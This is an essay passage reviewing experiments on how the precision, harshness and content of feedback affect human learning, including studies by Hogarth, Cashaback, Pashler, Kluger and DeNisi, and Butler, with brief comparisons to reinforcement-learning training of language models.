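In 1972 Smoll looked for a point where more precise feedback stops helping. Forty-five people each bowled a small ball 60 times, trying for 70% of their top speed. After each attempt, one group heard the ball's time to the hundredth of a second, one heard it to the tenth, and one heard only a verbal category. The groups that heard numbers did better than the group that heard categories, but hearing hundredths was no better than hearing tenths.

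Random variation in the throws could explain this, even if people have no trouble taking in finer detail. If a bowler's times vary from throw to throw with a standard deviation of a tenth of a second, rounding each report to the nearest tenth adds only about 8% to the variance. Reporting hundredths would describe the last throw more precisely, but it would give the bowler, or a computer program learning the same task, little more help with the next one.

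In some studies, very precise feedback made people worse, which is harder to explain because anyone who hears "0.437 seconds late" can round it to 0.4. In a 1974 article on precision and the pause after feedback, Rogers reported that 80 adults turning a knob did better with more precise feedback. But 45 adults who had to time a movement did best with a middle level of precision. Newell and Kennedy found a similar pattern in 160 children in 1978. Thomas, Mitchell and Solmon found in 1979 that 54 children did worse with more precise feedback, both during practice and in a retention test.

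Sousa Mendes and Bandeira Godinho suggest that learners who find a number hard to use turn it into a category such as "a bit long". On this account, they end up with coarse feedback anyway, and the conversion leaves them less time to work out a correction before the next attempt. The idea fits the results for children, although the review includes only seven experiments on children's performance during practice and two on their retention.

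People might also do worse because they correct too much. Suppose a bowler's aim is already right and each miss is due to chance. If the bowler corrects every miss in full, the variance of the throws doubles. Correcting only a tenth of each miss increases the variance by about 5%. A person who hears an exact number may be tempted to correct in full, and a program that makes large updates in response to noisy scores has the same problem. In both cases, smaller corrections fix the problem without making the feedback less precise.

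Knowing the size of a miss therefore helps mostly by giving the learner information that narrows the search. This matters most when the learner is still too far from success to get any hits. Extra digits stop helping once they are finer than the learner's own variation from one attempt to the next. Both effects should apply to programs as well as people. The harms of excessive precision seem mostly limited to people, except for overcorrection, which can affect programs too.

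The effect of seeing an error also depends partly on how the human brain works. van Mastrigt and colleagues report that people adjust automatically to an error they see, and that any delay between the movement and the sight of the error greatly weakens the adjustment. Learning from hits and misses relies more on deliberate strategy and is hardly affected by a delay of a few seconds. The delayed error has the same size and direction as the immediate one, so the difference must come from how the brain uses it.

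## What happens when good and bad performances are scored further apart?

Telling people how far they missed, rather than only "hit" or "miss", gives them more information. Another way to change feedback is to keep the same kind of score but widen the gaps between the scores for the same performances. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, tried this in five experiments at the University of Chicago.

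Their participants played a game of choosing numbers. On each turn, a player saw the value of a variable called W and chose a number, Q, from 1 to 1,000. The computer then showed a score:

score = 500 − a(Q − D)²

D is the right answer, which players did not see. It equalled 20 times W, minus 1,020, plus a small random error, so a player who worked out the rule could come close every time. The researchers asked players to get as many points as possible but did not explain how the computer calculated them. (The screen also showed two unexplained variables, A and B. Whenever Q was too high, A equalled D, so an observant player could have found the right answer there.)

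The penalty for a miss is the miss squared, multiplied by the constant *a*. A miss of 50 is 2,500 when squared, so the penalty is 25 points if *a* is 0.01, 125 if *a* is 0.05 and 1,250 if *a* is 0.50.

| Size of the miss | Lenient scale (*a* = 0.01) | Middle scale (*a* = 0.05) | Harsh scale (*a* = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 499 | 495 | 450 |
| 50 | 475 | 375 | −750 |
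| 100 | 400 | 0 | −4,500 |
| 200 | 100 | −1,500 | −19,500 |

All three scales are accurate, because a smaller miss always gets a higher score. If *a* were 0, every choice would score 500, and the score would give no information about D, just as a pass mark of 20 gives no information about five essays that all pass.

Once *a* is above zero, increasing it adds less information than it seems to. *Learning to Make Decisions* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1989), an earlier report on the same research, pointed out that the scores on any scale are a linear function of the scores on another. Someone who knew the formula could work out that the miss was 50 from either a score of 475 on the lenient scale or −750 on the harsh one. The players didn't know the formula, so they had to judge for themselves whether a score was good.

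### The middle scale worked best

In the first experiment, 121 people each played two rounds of 30 turns on one of the three scales. To compare the groups, the researchers measured performance as 500 minus the player's average miss, whichever scale the player had seen.

| Scale | Performance, Round 1 | Performance, Round 2 | Average miss, Round 2 | Players averaging above zero points, Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
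| Lenient | 297 | 350 | 150 | 68% |
| Middle | 313 | 394 | 106 | 46% |
| Harsh | 281 | 339 | 161 | 5% |

Performance rose and then fell as the scale became harsher, forming an inverted U. The differences in Round 1 could easily be due to chance, but in Round 2 the middle group did significantly better than both others. Its members also gave better explanations of how the game worked, scoring 4.0 on an index of understanding, compared with 2.5 for the lenient group and 2.2 for the harsh group. This suggests they had learned more of the rule and were not just reacting to their last score.

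Still, the game was hard for everyone. A player who ignored W and always chose 380, the average right answer, would have a performance of about 387. Only the middle group did better, and only slightly. A player who knew the rule would miss by about 16 on average because of the random error in D.

Half the players could also earn one cent for each point their average score was above zero. Over the two rounds, paid players on the lenient scale performed much better than unpaid ones (359 against 289). Pay made almost no difference on the middle scale (351 against 356). On the harsh scale, paid players did slightly worse (301 against 319), although that difference on its own could be due to chance. The effect of pay differed significantly between the scales.

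Under the pay rule, players on the harsh scale had little financial reason to improve. A single miss of more than about 173 meant they could not finish a round above zero, even if their other 29 choices were perfect, and their average miss in Round 1 was 219. For most of them, pay was an extreme case of coarse feedback because they would earn nothing whether or not they improved. Hogarth and colleagues looked for signs that these players had given up, such as spending less time or performing worse near the end of a round, and found none.

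A later experiment with 80 people instead used a smoother rule that paid at least a little for poor performance and more for better performance. Under this rule, pay had no significant effect on performance with either the lenient or the harsh scale, so the earlier difference may have depended on the sharp cut-off at zero.

The evidence for the inverted U comes only from the first experiment, because none of the other four put a new group on the middle scale. The pattern may also apply only to tasks of a certain difficulty. In an easier game described in the 1989 report, 66 people ordered stock for an imaginary shop where demand depended only on the temperature, and the harshness of the scoring had no significant effect on their accuracy. Players who make only small errors get similar scores on any of the scales.

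### Information against perceived failure

Hogarth and colleagues attribute the inverted U to two opposing effects of a larger *a*. It makes the score more sensitive to misses, which gives players more opportunity to learn, but it also produces more negative scores, which players take as failure. People tend to keep and refine strategies that seem to work and abandon those that seem to fail. Most possible strategies are bad, so a player who keeps switching will do worse, at least for a while.

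The researchers express this as a formula:

performance = k(b*a*^λ − c*a*)

Because λ lies between 0 and 1, the benefit, b*a*^λ, rises quickly at first and then levels off, while the harm, c*a*, grows steadily. If λ is ½, performance peaks when *a* = (b/2c)², and at four times that harshness the harm cancels the benefit. Money is supposed to increase both b and c, because it makes people stick more closely to what works and search harder when nothing seems to work. The formula makes the argument precise, but three values of *a* are too few to distinguish it from any other curve that rises and then falls.

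There is some evidence that players switched strategies. The researchers measured how much each player's choices varied for reasons unrelated to W. In Round 2 this variation was 107 on the lenient scale, 96 on the middle scale and 144 on the harsh scale. The harsh group was the most erratic. The middle group did better than the lenient group but was not significantly more consistent. However, the measure can't distinguish deliberately trying new strategies from carelessness.

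In another experiment, researchers changed what counted as failure without changing the scale. They gave 80 players a falsely low or falsely high figure for other students' typical score. In the first round, players given the high figure performed better than those given the low one on the lenient scale (299 against 280) and worse on the harsh scale (250 against 298). The theory predicts this, because a high target makes a poor score feel worse. In the second round the pattern was no longer significant.

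Two other results fit the theory less well. In the experiment with the smoother pay rule, 60% of players on the harsh scale said they had thought about giving up, against 25% on the lenient scale, yet the two groups performed almost equally well. The researchers also asked 41 people to find out how the game worked without worrying about their scores. Failure no longer mattered, so the harsh scale should have had an advantage. In a later paid round, players who had learned on the harsh scale averaged 405 and those from the lenient scale averaged 389, a difference that could be chance. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to ignore a bad score even when told to.

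A more direct test would be to replace the 500 in the formula with, say, 100,000. A miss of 50 on the harsh scale would then score 98,750 instead of −750, and the gaps between scores would stay the same. If negative numbers cause the harm, most of it should disappear. Hogarth and colleagues note that the constant affects whether scores are negative, but they kept it at 500 throughout.

### When players could see the right answer

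In the fifth experiment, the computer showed players both D and the score after each choice. The researchers expected this to remove the harm from harsh scores, because players could now judge a choice by how far it was from the right answer. A miss of 50 still scored −750 on the harsh scale, but the player could see that it was fairly close.

Players on the harsh scale now did better. In Round 2 they missed by about 17 on average, compared with about 40 for players on the lenient scale. An average miss of 17 is close to the smallest that the random error in D allows. The difference between the groups was significant in Rounds 2 and 3.

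This result is weak evidence that harsh scores are more informative, although Hogarth and colleagues took it as support for their theory. Under either scale, a player who chose 400 and then saw that the right answer was 450 knew they had missed by 50, so the score added no information about D. The harsh scale more likely made people try harder. The harshly scored group spent 21 minutes on Round 2, compared with 17 minutes for the lenient group, and the effect of the scale was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for time.

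The researchers also excluded 11 of the 90 people they recruited, either because their results were far from the rest of their group or because they took less than 20 minutes or more than three hours. Ten of the 11 were on the harsh scale, and they made up about a fifth of that group. Most of the 11 had rushed through the game and improved little or not at all. If all 11 had averaged 350 in Round 2, including them would have made the two groups about equal (455 for harsh and 457 for lenient). Hogarth and colleagues advise caution and suggest that harsh scores still hurt a minority of players.

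Showing the right answer may also help people learn from being told they were wrong. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, asked 260 people to guess which of two symbols had a certain meaning. They told some people that all their guesses were correct and others that all were incorrect. With two options, either message reveals the answer, but on a later test people told they were correct got 86% right, while those told they were incorrect got 62%. When the researchers also displayed the right answer, the scores were 85% and 75%, and the gap was no longer significant. The reduction in the gap was not significant either, so this evidence is only suggestive.

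People told "incorrect" had to work out that the other symbol was right and remember it, which may explain some of the gap. A policy with only two possible answers would not have this difficulty, because making one answer less probable makes the other more probable.

### Steep and gentle slopes

Cashaback, Lao and colleagues (2019), in *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning*, scored good and bad performances further apart without using negative scores. People reached toward a target without seeing their hand. The researchers told them that each hit would earn a reward, but the computer actually gave rewards with a probability that depended on the angle of the reach. A reward made the target expand, played a pleasant sound and counted toward a payment of up to five Canadian dollars.

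The chance of a reward rose steeply for 40 people as they moved their aim to one side, and gently for another 40. The researchers measured the change in aim in standard deviations of each person's own reaches, so that people with steady and unsteady hands in each group faced the same slope.

| Change from the person's usual aim | Chance of a reward, steep slope | Chance of a reward, gentle slope |
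|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation the wrong way | 11% | 22% |
| None | 33% | 33% |
| 1 standard deviation the right way | 56% | 44% |
| 2 standard deviations the right way | 78% | 56% |
| 3 to 6 standard deviations the right way | 100% | 67% |

Each person made 350 reaches with rewards. People on the steep slope changed their aim significantly faster than people on the gentle slope. The researchers classed people as learners if their aim over the last 100 of these reaches had moved at least one standard deviation in the right direction. Thirty-seven people on the steep slope met this criterion, compared with 29 on the gentle slope.

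Chance alone would make the gentle slope harder to learn from. Suppose someone compares their usual aim with an aim one standard deviation away in the better direction. On the steep slope, the difference in rewards would be twice its standard error after about 38 reaches at each aim. On the gentle slope, this would take about 152 reaches at each aim. When the slope is halved, a person or program needs four times as many attempts to detect the same change in aim.

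People don't have to make this comparison deliberately. Cashaback and colleagues reproduced their results with a simple model. After a rewarded reach, the model moves its aim 40% of the way toward where the hand went. After an unrewarded reach, it keeps its aim but varies the next reach more. Rewarded reaches fall more often on the better side, so the aim drifts that way without the model ever calculating the slope. For a given amount of variation, doubling a straight slope doubles the average drift per reach.

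This is close to the policy-gradient method used to train language models, with a reward of 1 or 0 in place of the advantage. This similarity is a good reason to expect the effect of slope to carry over to programs, where it appears as the effect of reward variance on training speed.

The steep slope also led to a higher peak, so people on it got more rewards as they improved. Those extra rewards may have motivated people as well as informing them, and the experiment can't fully separate this from the effect of the slope. Faster improvement in practice also may not last. *Reinforcement learning in motor skill acquisition* (Bacelar, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) recorded 134 people's brain responses to feedback as they learned to toss bean bags at a target. The average size of a response linked to better-than-expected results did not predict their accuracy the next day.

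Other evidence on slope is mixed. Bohil and Maddox found that people sorting items into two categories came closer to the best strategy when rewards fell more steeply away from it. But Cashaback and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikooyan and Ahmed in which points rose with accuracy along one of two curves, and the curve that produced more learning changed during the experiment. Cashaback and colleagues suggest that people may not value twice as many points twice as much, so they made all their rewards the same size.

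### A valley between two slopes

In a second experiment, Cashaback and colleagues rewarded 40 people's usual aim 33% of the time. The chance of reward rose steeply to 100% on one side of that aim and gently to 67% on the other.

By the end, 26 people had moved up the steep side, nine had moved up the gentle side and five had stayed near the middle. The nine had settled for a 67% chance of a reward when they could have had 100%. Where people ended up depended partly on early luck. Those whose first reward came on the steep side usually ended up there. A first reward on the gentle side predicted little, but people who were still getting rewards there by their fifteenth success usually stayed.

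With the settings that fitted the first experiment, the model produced similar proportions. It learns only from reaches near its current aim, so once it has climbed the gentle side, it rarely gets a reward that would lead it back across the valley. Such a learner is more likely to climb a steeper slope, but that doesn't guarantee it will find the highest peak. The steep side always led to the better peak in this experiment, but a learner that follows only nearby rewards would probably also climb a steep slope to a worse one.

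### Would harsh scores harm a program?

The steep slope in Cashaback and colleagues' study made good and bad aims easier to tell apart because it widened the difference in the chance of a reward, while the randomness in each reward stayed about the same. The harsh scale in Hogarth and colleagues' study didn't have this advantage because it multiplied the effects of the random error in D along with everything else.

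GRPO would therefore learn equally well from the lenient, middle and harsh scales, just as it would from the timid examiner's marks and the full scale. Without the division by the standard deviation, the harsh scale would produce updates 50 times as large as the lenient scale for the same set of choices. That might help a program that was learning too slowly or cause another program to overshoot, but a developer could get the same effect by changing the update size directly. Larger updates can't make up for a gentle slope, because they also amplify the luck.

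A program that used raw scores, without subtracting an average, could behave a little like Hogarth and colleagues' players. Each negative score would make the program less likely to repeat the choice it had just tried, even if that choice was the best so far. Over many attempts these effects would average out, because worse choices would be penalized more, but over a few attempts they could make learning erratic. Subtracting the average largely solves this for a program, but a person who sees −750 has to decide what to compare it with.

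The two studies also suggest that reacting to failure is not harmful in itself. In Cashaback and colleagues' simulations, more variation from reach to reach sped up learning. Their model explores around its current aim and changes that aim only after a new success. By contrast, according to Hogarth and colleagues, players who saw repeated negative scores abandoned their strategies, including some that were nearly right.

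## What do marks, correct answers and explanations each teach?

Players in Hogarth and colleagues' number game made much more accurate choices once the computer showed them the right answer after each one. Teachers also decide how much to reveal. If a pupil answers 18.85 to Partchev's question about the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm, the teacher can give a verdict ("wrong"), the correct answer ("28.27") or an explanation ("you worked out the circumference; for the area, multiply π by the radius squared").

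The mark, the correct answer and the explanation are all accurate, but they prepare the pupil for different questions. A pupil who gets only the mark still has to find the right answer. A pupil who memorises the correct answer, 28.27, can answer the same question next time, but not one about a circle with a radius of 5 cm. A pupil who understands the explanation can answer both.

A mark such as 7 out of 10 adds up ten verdicts and contains less information than they do separately. If the teacher doesn't show which three answers were wrong, there are 120 possible combinations. The experiments on verdicts described here mostly gave one for each question. (Education researchers often call a verdict "knowledge of results", a term with a broader meaning in motor-skill research.)

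### Learning foreign words

Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005), in *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, taught 258 people 20 words of Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda. Everyone saw each word twice with its English translation. Most people then took two tests in the same session, in which they typed a translation or said they couldn't guess. After each response, some went straight on to the next word. The others spent five seconds looking at a blank screen, the word "correct" or "incorrect", or the correct translation. A week later, everyone took a final test without feedback.

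Only the people who saw the correct translations improved between the first two tests. Those who saw verdicts did slightly worse on the second test. When people had missed a word on the first test, seeing the correct translation increased their chance of recalling it a week later by 494%, compared with no feedback. Verdicts gave no significant benefit. The increase is so large partly because people without feedback recalled few of the words they had missed. They must have recalled fewer than 17%, because a 494% increase from any higher starting point would exceed 100%.

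Because of the blank screen, extra time cannot explain the gain. Some of it could have come from studying the word again when the translation appeared. But studying a word again should also have helped people remember the words they had got right, and feedback made little difference to those. A week later, all four groups correctly translated between 51% and 60% of the words they had first got right with very high confidence.

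Feedback on correct answers may be more useful if it comes later. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback: Spacing and the Delay-Retention Effect*, taught students trivia and showed them the answers either immediately after each question or at least several minutes later. The delay made students more likely to remember answers they had got right at first, but it had little effect on whether they corrected their mistakes. Smith and Kimball attribute this to spacing, people's tendency to remember material better when they study it at separate times. Spacing is a fact about human memory, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit in a language model.

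In the Luganda experiment, the word "correct" did not detectably strengthen correct answers, although Thorndike theorized that the word "right" strengthens a response by satisfying the learner. Pashler and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught people obscure facts. They argue that feedback works by letting learners infer which response will count as correct in future. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) conclude from earlier research that the benefit of feedback depends largely on whether it includes the correct response.

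### How much "wrong" rules out

Someone who translates *leero* as "river" and sees only "incorrect" has ruled out one English word among thousands, and still doesn't know that it means "today". Someone who couldn't guess learns nothing from being marked incorrect. But if a question has only two possible answers, "incorrect" gives the learner as much information as the correct answer would, because only one option is left.

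The table shows what happens between these extremes. It assumes that one answer is right and that the learner initially considers every possible answer equally likely. The last column applies to a policy that GRPO trains on groups of eight attempts. A group is useful only if it includes both passes and failures.

| Possible answers | Chance that the next guess is right after one "wrong" | Chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers |
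|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 33% | 90% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Verdicts on open questions are therefore weak because they carry little information, and this should hold for people and programs alike. How weak they are also depends on how many attempts the learner gets. The people learning Luganda had only one more test in the first session on which to try a different translation, while a policy can make thousands of attempts. People may also fail to use the information they have, as in Keith and colleagues' experiment with two symbols.

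A developer who has the correct answer can train a model on it directly, without waiting for the model to find it. This makes the answer more probable even if the model would almost never have produced it. Pashler and colleagues note that their results fit neural-network models of learning, which adjust according to the difference between the response the learner tends to give and the correct one. Knowing only that an answer to an open question is wrong isn't enough to calculate that difference.

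A preference label is like a mark on a two-option question. It shows which of the two answers is preferred, but not whether a third would be better than both.

### Averages across many experiments

Researchers have combined the results of many classroom and laboratory experiments in meta-analyses. They usually express each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.05 means the average learner with feedback does better than 52% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.49 means they do better than 69%.

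In *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes*, Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015) calculated those average effects of verdicts and explanations from 40 studies. Correct answers fell in between, at 0.32. Explanations had a particular advantage when the test required more than simple recall, as the example of the two circles suggests. But the 70 individual effects ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so some feedback appeared to do considerable harm and some to help a great deal.

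Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong (2019), in *Supporting learning from text*, found the same order in experiments where people read a whole text, answered questions and then got feedback. They didn't find it when the questions and feedback interrupted the reading. The table shows the average effects from both meta-analyses, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Setting | Verdict | Correct answer | Explanation |
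|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based learning | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Texts, feedback after reading | 0.14 (12) | 0.61 (13) | 0.92 (6) |
| Texts, feedback during reading | 0.39 (11) | 0.14 (30) | 0.25 (24) |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. So could the difference between correct answers and explanations after reading, because only six comparisons tested explanations. Swart and colleagues suggest that a long message in the middle of a text takes up working memory that the reader needs to follow the argument. If so, the loss comes from the limits of human working memory, and the explanation is no less informative.

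In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, the largest of these meta-analyses, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 435 studies covering about 61,000 people. After removing extreme results, they found an average effect of 0.48 for feedback of all kinds. They divided feedback into three types, but these don't match the distinction between verdicts, correct answers and explanations.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Share of variation beyond chance (I²) |
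|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 69% |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 81% |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 74% |

"Corrective" feedback combines verdicts with correct answers, so we can't tell from its average effect which of them helped. "High-information" feedback includes advice on how students can manage their attention, emotions or motivation, so it covers more than explanations of mistakes.

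The last column shows that most of the variation within each type reflects real differences between studies, rather than chance differences between samples. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effects of corrective feedback have a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, about as large as the gap between the averages for corrective and high-information feedback. The type of feedback is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in a particular classroom. Students' prior knowledge may be one reason. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) found that verdicts and correct answers on mathematics problems could help or hinder learning, depending on how much students already knew.

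### Why the averages can mislead

A newer meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024), combined 116 tests of digital feedback from articles published between 2004 and 2019. Contrary to the usual order, simple feedback, such as a verdict, had the largest average effect (0.64), and the most informative kind, such as the correct answer with an explanation, had the smallest (0.21).

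The choice of comparison group may explain some of this. Brummer and colleagues report an average effect of 0.61 when the comparison group got no feedback, but only 0.27 when it got some. Suppose that, compared with no feedback, a verdict raises scores by 0.3 and an explanation by 0.5. The effect will then be 0.2 in an experiment that compares explanations with verdicts, and 0.3 in one that compares verdicts with no feedback. If a meta-analysis compares these two results, explanations will appear less effective than verdicts, even though they are more effective.

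Brummer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for the kind of comparison group and what the feedback focused on, such as the task or the process of learning. Adding the amount of information in the feedback did not improve the model. The reversed order is therefore weak evidence that explanations teach less than verdicts, but the more familiar order in the other meta-analyses has a similar weakness. Researchers randomly assign people to groups within an experiment, but they don't randomly assign types of feedback to experiments, so studies of explanations may involve different subjects, ages and tests from studies of verdicts.

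In the text experiments, Swart and colleagues found an average effect of 0.50 for university students and 0.09 for secondary school pupils. The school studies also interrupted the reading more often, so it is hard to tell whether the readers' age or the timing of the feedback explains the difference. In Wisniewski and colleagues' data, the average effect was 0.63 in studies that compared students before and after feedback and 0.42 in studies with a control group. Wisniewski and colleagues also relied on the studies' abstracts to classify the feedback, and abstracts may leave out important details.

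Meta-analyses by Wisniewski and colleagues and by Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen both found that more informative feedback works better. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wisniewski and colleagues took data from the other meta-analysis and the two results are therefore not independent.

Randomly assigning students to different types of feedback within one experiment gives a fairer comparison. In *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning* (2012), van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues did this at a Dutch higher-education institute. One group saw correct answers and explanations immediately, another saw them after a delay, and a third was told only whether their answers were right, also after a delay. The type of feedback had no significant effect on a later assessment. This one result doesn't show that explanations are useless, but it is a reason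 not to expect the average effects in every course.

### When the right answer depends on luck

When a student learns vocabulary, the correct answer is what they need to learn. A doctor learning to predict which patients will recover has a harder problem, because each outcome is the correct answer for only one patient, and the doctor needs to learn how symptoms relate to recovery in general. Luck also affects outcomes, so a sound prediction can turn out wrong.

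Psychologists study this kind of learning with artificial cues. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Castellan (1972) showed 972 students squares and triangles made of vertical or horizontal bars. On each of 300 trials, students saw one figure, predicted whether an arrow would point left or right, and then saw the arrow. In one version of the task, one feature had a correlation of about 0.6 with the arrow's direction, and the other was useless. If both values of the useful feature are equally common, a student who always follows it will be right about 80% of the time, and no rule can do better.

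The arrow is accurate feedback on the prediction but noisy feedback on the rule behind it, because the best rule fails one time in five and its opposite succeeds just as often. Reacting too strongly to single outcomes therefore makes predictions less accurate. A student who finds the best rule but reverses it after every wrong prediction will use the right rule only 80% of the time and will be right on only 68% of predictions, compared with 80% for a student who keeps the best rule.

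A person or program that kept careful records would do better, but would still need more examples as the noise increased. With a correlation of 0.6, the difference in average outcome between the feature's two values would be twice its standard error after about 7 predictions. With a correlation of 0.2, this would take about 96 predictions, and with 0.1, about 400. Hogarth and colleagues' players faced far less noise when they saw the right answer, which may be why it taught them so much.

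In principle, researchers could spare people this work by telling them how the features relate to the outcomes. Castellan tried this with short messages after every 10 or 20 predictions. One kind of message showed how useful each feature had been, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). A second kind showed how heavily the student had relied on each feature, and a third showed both. A fourth kind gave the percentage of correct predictions, like a mark on a test.

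None of the messages improved performance. Castellan concluded that all of them except the percentage made it worse, although the share of correct predictions did not differ systematically between types of message. Students could have worked out the percentage themselves by counting. The other messages may have been hard to turn into a rule, and some were unreliable because they covered only the most recent predictions. With 20 predictions, the estimated correlation for a useless feature has a standard error of about 0.2, so the feature could easily seem somewhat useful.

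According to Castellan, earlier research had found that telling people how the cues related to the outcomes improved their judgements when both were quantities instead of two-way categories. In a study that Hammond reported in 1971, graphs and verbal descriptions helped people with a relationship that was mostly curved, but correlations did not. Correlations describe such relationships badly. For example, if a medicine works best at a moderate dose, the correlation between dose and benefit can be zero, even if the dose determines the benefit exactly.

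## When does feedback leave people worse off?

Castellan's students predicted no better after reading accurate messages about the task, and some messages may have made them worse. Such results are common. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who got feedback and people who did not, totaling 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but in more than a third of the comparisons (38%, according to *Performance Management*, a book for managers), the people who got it did worse.

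Chance explains only part of the negative results. The average comparison had 39 observations, or about 20 people per group. If feedback always helped by 0.41 standard deviations, comparisons of that size would still come out negative roughly 10% of the time, but 38% did. Bad news does not explain the rest, since telling people about their failures had about the same average effect as telling them about their successes.

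Psychologists had been finding harmful effects of feedback since the early twentieth century. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), blame an influential 1956 review by Ammons for some of the neglect of these findings. Ammons cited Sidney Pressey's conclusion that students usually learned better with a machine that immediately showed them whether their multiple-choice answers were right. But he left out Pressey's report that the machine had made students worse at learning Russian vocabulary.

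### Attention on the self

Kluger and DeNisi explain the harm with a theory about attention. People compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and feedback changes which ones. A pupil who reads "your last paragraph contradicts your first" will probably think about the paragraphs, while one who reads "you are the weakest writer in the class" will probably think about being weak. Thinking about being weak takes attention away from the essay and stirs up emotions that can get in the way of writing it.

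Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by checking which features of the experiments went with larger or smaller effects. Feedback helped less if it contained praise or destructive criticism, both of which are likely to make people think about themselves. It helped more if people also had a goal, and if the task was simple or familiar, which leaves more attention to spare.

These results fit the theory, but they aren't a very strong test of it. Kluger and DeNisi inferred where people's attention went from the wording and setting of the feedback. They also compared separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. And because the theory says attention to the self can improve performance on simple tasks but harm it on complex ones, it needs a good account of what makes a task complex. Kluger and DeNisi say they have no account that would explain, for example, why feedback works differently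 for tennis players and managers. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* calls the role of task characteristics "still poorly understood".

Feedback can do this kind of harm only to a learner who has a self-image to protect and too little attention for both that and the task. The update rule that trains a policy involves neither a self-image nor limited attention. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't read its score. A separate calculation uses the score to change the policy's parameters. A model that is praised or insulted in its prompt is in a position more like the pupil's, but only experiments on models can show whether its next answer gets worse.

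### Grades, comments and both

*Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler, 1988) compared grades and comments as feedback in twelve classes of Israeli pupils aged about 11. Four classes got grades, four got comments and four got both. In each of three sessions, the pupils made words from a set of letters and did a creative task. In the first and last sessions, the creative task was to think of uses for objects. The pupils got feedback on the first two sessions. Before the third, the experimenters told them that nobody would evaluate that session's work.

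The grades ran from 40 to 99, and the experimenters told pupils that a grade showed how they had done relative to their classmates. Each comment was a single sentence, for example that the pupil had thought of quite a few correct words and could perhaps think of more long ones. Butler analysed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter. The table shows averages across both groups.

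| Feedback | Word score, first session | Word score, last session | Uses score, first session | Uses score, last session | Interest in the last session (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 14.5 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 |
| Grades | 14.8 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 4.4 |
| Both | 14.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 12.1 | 4.9 |

Pupils who got only comments improved, while those who got grades, with or without comments, got worse. On the word task, pupils who got both did significantly worse than pupils who got grades alone.

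Pupils seem to have paid less attention to the comment when they also got a grade. When the experimenters asked pupils to recall their feedback, 95% of those who had got only a comment remembered at least part of it, compared with 45% of those who had also got a grade. Pupils with grades also made less use of the advice. In the comments-only classes, 87% of pupils advised to find more short words found more of them, compared with 42% of pupils advised to find more long words. In the classes that got both comments and grades, the figures were 31% and 24%, so which advice a pupil received made little difference.

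Strong pupils who got only grades performed well as long as they expected more grades. In the second session, they averaged 25.0 on the word task, almost the same as strong pupils who got comments (25.4). In the last session, when they no longer expected a grade, they averaged 16.5, while the comments group averaged 24.3. Butler argues that grades shift pupils from trying to master a task to trying to prove their ability, so they lose interest in the task when it no longer lets them do that.

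The grades discriminated much better than the comments, which told everyone in the same words that they had done fairly well. But the grades also compared pupils with their classmates and gave no advice unless a comment came with them. Any of these differences could have caused the harm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finer judgements. A private score might have done less harm.

This experiment had no class without feedback for comparison, so boredom may account for some of the decline. *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler and Nisan, 1986), an earlier experiment with 261 pupils, included a no-feedback group. According to Butler, performance in that experiment improved more after comments than after either grades or no feedback.

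Butler also assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed the pupils as if they had been assigned individually. Classmates share a teacher and affect one another's mood, so their scores tend to be similar. If differences between classes accounted for 20% of the variation in scores, the 44 pupils in each group would provide only about as much evidence as 15 individually assigned pupils. The differences between feedback groups are large enough that they would probably remain after correcting for this, but they are less certain than the published statistics suggest.

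*A Meta-Analysis on the Impact of Grades and Comments on Academic Motivation and Achievement* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) found more mixed effects of grades. Grades improved achievement but reduced motivation compared with no feedback. They led to lower achievement and poorer motivation compared with comments.

### Coarse grades for students who care about rank

The economists Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos used game theory in *Grading exams* (2010) to argue that a teacher may get more work out of students by telling them less about how they did, even if the students care only about beating their classmates.

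| Student | Marks without work | Marks with work |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70 to 79 | 75 to 95 |
| Weak | 50 to 59 | 60 to 69 |

If a teacher announces exact marks for two students, the stronger one always comes first. Neither can change the ranking, so neither has a reason to work.

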